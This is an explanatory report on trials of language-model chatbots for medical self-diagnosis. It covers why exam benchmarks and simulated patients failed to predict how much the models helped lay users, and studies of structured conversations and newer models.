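Participants gave little sign of noticing that GPT-4o had not helped them. In a survey afterwards, Bean and colleagues found that people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, and about as confident in their own answers. A developer with only that survey would have thought GPT-4o was helping.

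### Where the help was lost

The table's first three rows show two separate losses. When users described the case in their own words, a relevant condition came up in about 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when the model saw the full text. Then at most half of those conversations led to a relevant condition in the participant's answer. As a rough calculation,

0.949 × 0.723 × 0.503 = 0.345.

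The first number is the model's accuracy with the full text. The second is the share of that accuracy left after users described the case, and the third is the share of users who reported a relevant condition once it had come up in the conversation. The calculation uses the upper limit of 34.5 per cent and assumes that every right answer came from the conversation. If the model's accuracy with the full text had been 100 per cent and the other two numbers had stayed the same, the result would have risen from 34.5 to 36.4 per cent. Halving the losses measured by the second and third numbers would have raised it to about 61 per cent.

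To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, some because the model asked. In a gallstones case, the user never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two participants given the haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding, though Bean and colleagues treat the different advice as inconsistency between similar messages. The advice to lie down was still dangerous, and a doctor who heard those three symptoms would have asked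 when the headache began.

The models made other mistakes that a user might struggle to spot. In two transcripts, a model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In another, a model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number to a user in the UK.

The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were right, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some users did correct a model, including one in a kidney stone case who reached the right answer after Llama 3 at first misread the symptoms.

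### Why exam questions did not predict the result

The team also tested the models on 236 multiple-choice questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. The questions came from MedQA, a benchmark drawn from medical licensing exams, and the models usually beat the pass mark of about 60 per cent. For each combination of model and scenario, the team compared the MedQA score with how well participants had done. The MedQA score was higher than the participants' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations, and higher than their score for choosing a course of action in 26. In several combinations, the model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 per cent. The MedQA and participant scores were largely uncorrelated.

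An exam question describes a patient in terms a doctor has already chosen, includes the important facts, and lists the possible answers. It therefore measures only the first of the three numbers in the calculation above. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap".

The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap. The benchmark had only 6 questions on tinnitus and 10 on subarachnoid haemorrhage, so one more right answer on tinnitus would raise a model's score by 17 points. Noise of that size could hide a moderate correlation, but it could not explain why exam scores were higher than users' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons. The trial included only three models, so it also can't show whether models with better exam results help people more.

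### Why simulated patients did not predict it either

A conversation with a simulated patient should be a more realistic test than an exam, since it includes the stage that exams omit. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. They told it to act as someone with no medical knowledge, describe the symptoms in everyday language and then answer the same two questions as the human participants.

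The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3 per cent of the time, both well above the human results. They also varied far less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did, so ten runs of one model with one prompt are closer to one patient repeating a conversation than to ten different people.

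Simulated scores for naming conditions had no relation to human ones. For the course of action, the regression slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so a scenario in which all the simulated patients succeeded had a human score only 20 to 33 points higher than one in which they all failed. A difference in scale explains part of this. If human scores ran from 20 to 80 per cent and simulated scores from 0 to 100, the slope would be only about 0.6 even if both ranked the scenarios identically. Scale does not explain the near-zero slopes for naming conditions.

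### The same model with medical students

GPT-4o did much better in a trial with trained users. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 68 students at Marburg University in Germany diagnosed three written cases. Half, the control group, could use books and websites. The other half first answered with the same resources and then answered again with GPT-4o. Students with the model put the right diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for the control group.

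| Right diagnosis in first place | Control group | GPT-4o alone | Students with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasculitis and lupus cases | 21% | 99% | 90% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis case | 56% | 18% | 53% |
| All three | 32% | 72% | 77% |

The first row comes from subtracting the arthritis case from the totals, because the paper repeats its overall percentages for the lupus case, apparently by mistake.

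Roemer and colleagues stress that the students also did better than the model alone. All of that advantage came from the arthritis case, in which GPT-4o usually suggested the juvenile form of the disease for a 20-year-old woman. The share of students with the right diagnosis fell from 73.5 per cent before they saw its answer to 52.9 per cent afterwards. Two students asked the model about the age limit for juvenile arthritis and kept their original answer. A member of the public would be unlikely to know to ask this.

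The design addressed the first problem that Bean and colleagues found, which was that users gave the model incomplete information. The researchers gave students a standard prompt, told them to enter the complete case, and made them repeat the step if they left anything out. GPT-4o then listed five diagnoses with a likelihood and a short explanation for each, so the students also had a ranking to work from.

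The comparison favours the model in some ways. Students who used it answered each case twice and took an average of 505 seconds, against 287 for the control group. The cases came from a public teaching site, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training, whereas Bean and colleagues wrote theirs from scratch. The trial also used only three cases, and a different mix could have shown a much smaller benefit. Still, the gain is too large for these flaws to explain easily, and it came from one of the models that had failed to help the public.

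Students' approval was again a poor indicator of where the model had helped. Nearly all (97.1 per cent) said they would use it again. Their confidence rose after they used the model but no longer predicted whether they were right.

### Doctors' questions and newer models

By late 2026, all three models in the British trial are old. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on what models can do, but doubt that better exam scores will lead to better results with users. Newer models do well when doctors write the questions. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) reports on a June *Nature Medicine* study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone. They compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general-purpose models did better on MedQA, on HealthBench (another medical benchmark)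 and on 100 questions based on real queries from physicians.

A panel of three AI models assessed the answers to the first two tests. OpenEvidence objected, as the paper's reviewers had, that the general-purpose models may have trained on the benchmark questions. The 100 clinical questions, which the team added in response, are better evidence. Three doctors judged each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written it. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that this kind of overall judgement favours models that write fluently. UpToDate criticised the small sample, and the team has published only some of the questions. A later preprint put OpenEvidence ahead, but the company helped collect the data and paid the doctors who judged the answers.

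If the June result holds, the systems that score higher on exams are also the ones experts prefer for answering doctors' questions. Neither exam scores nor expert preferences measure patient outcomes, and Ghassemi sees too little evidence to say that any of these systems improves them.

Newer models have also done poorly on the kind of problem the public brings. One of the researchers behind the British trial argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 52 per cent of emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes an experiment in which GPT-5 received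 identical text several times and gave both right and wrong answers on 42 per cent of cases. These tests used written cases and no human users, so they show faults in the models' advice but don't measure how much it would help a person.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) comes closer to the problem in the British transcripts by testing whether a model recognises that it needs more information before giving advice. The 11 models tested, including GPT-5.5, recognised this in an average of 33.5 per cent of such cases, even with a prompt that made them much less likely to ask for information they didn't need. The strongest models may have done better than that average. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* found that, for patients with low back pain, both models generally did better with answers to a structured questionnaire than with the patient's main complaint alone. Better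 questions can therefore recover some of the accuracy lost when patients give incomplete descriptions.

### A trial that changed only the conversation

Google tested that idea in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 866 conversations with 802 US adults who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. Every group used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so exam scores could not explain any difference between the groups. The control version had a minimal prompt, while the others had instructions to ask about the patient's situation, explain what to expect and build a list of questions for the doctor.

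After the structured conversation, 73.8 per cent of patients who answered a survey felt prepared, compared with 57.0 per cent in the control group. Clinicians who did not know the study's design judged 67.2 per cent of the structured sessions comprehensive, compared with 50.6 per cent of the control sessions. Changing how a model conducts a conversation can therefore improve patients' and clinicians' ratings even if its medical knowledge stays the same.

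The patients' ratings did not significantly correlate with the clinicians'. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that the two capture different aspects of quality. But they tested whether the correlations exceeded 0.30, so a weaker relation could still exist, and only one clinician judged each session, which adds noise. Both patients and clinicians were also rating the conversation, not the appointment that followed. The study had no group without a chatbot, and only 95 conversations led to a response in the follow-up survey two weeks later, so it provides little evidence about whether the appointments went better.

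Other recent studies leave the same gap. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, though they corrected or added to up to six conversations. The study had no comparison group. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review published in September 2026, found that evidence on symptom assessment and self-care came mostly from what people said about chatbots rather than what they did after using one.

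### Who the user is and what the conversation must do

Unlike the British public, the students had medical training and didn't have to decide what to tell the model. Someone with a stomach ache and no training has to choose which symptoms to mention and then judge the reply. Exam scores should be a better guide to a model's usefulness when a doctor asks it a precise question, because the question resembles an exam item and the doctor can check the answer.

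Medical training alone does not guarantee that a person will benefit from using a language model. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with a model did only slightly better at diagnosis than those without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. The way the students had to enter the case may therefore have mattered as much as their knowledge. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a trial in which members of the public give the model a complete case, or medical students describe a case from memory.

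Several trials with the public are testing parts of this. In the largest, described in a registry record copied by Syfrah (2025), 6,360 people in China used either DeepSeek or a search engine on 48 short cases. It finished in July 2025, but the record gives no results. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* lists a trial from Lahore that compares an ordinary chatbot with a structured one designed to handle incomplete descriptions and misread advice. Another trial, in Tundra Space's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, instead gives some of its 525 participants three minutes of training before they use ChatGPT or Gemini, and measures whether participants identify the right conditions and choose the right care.
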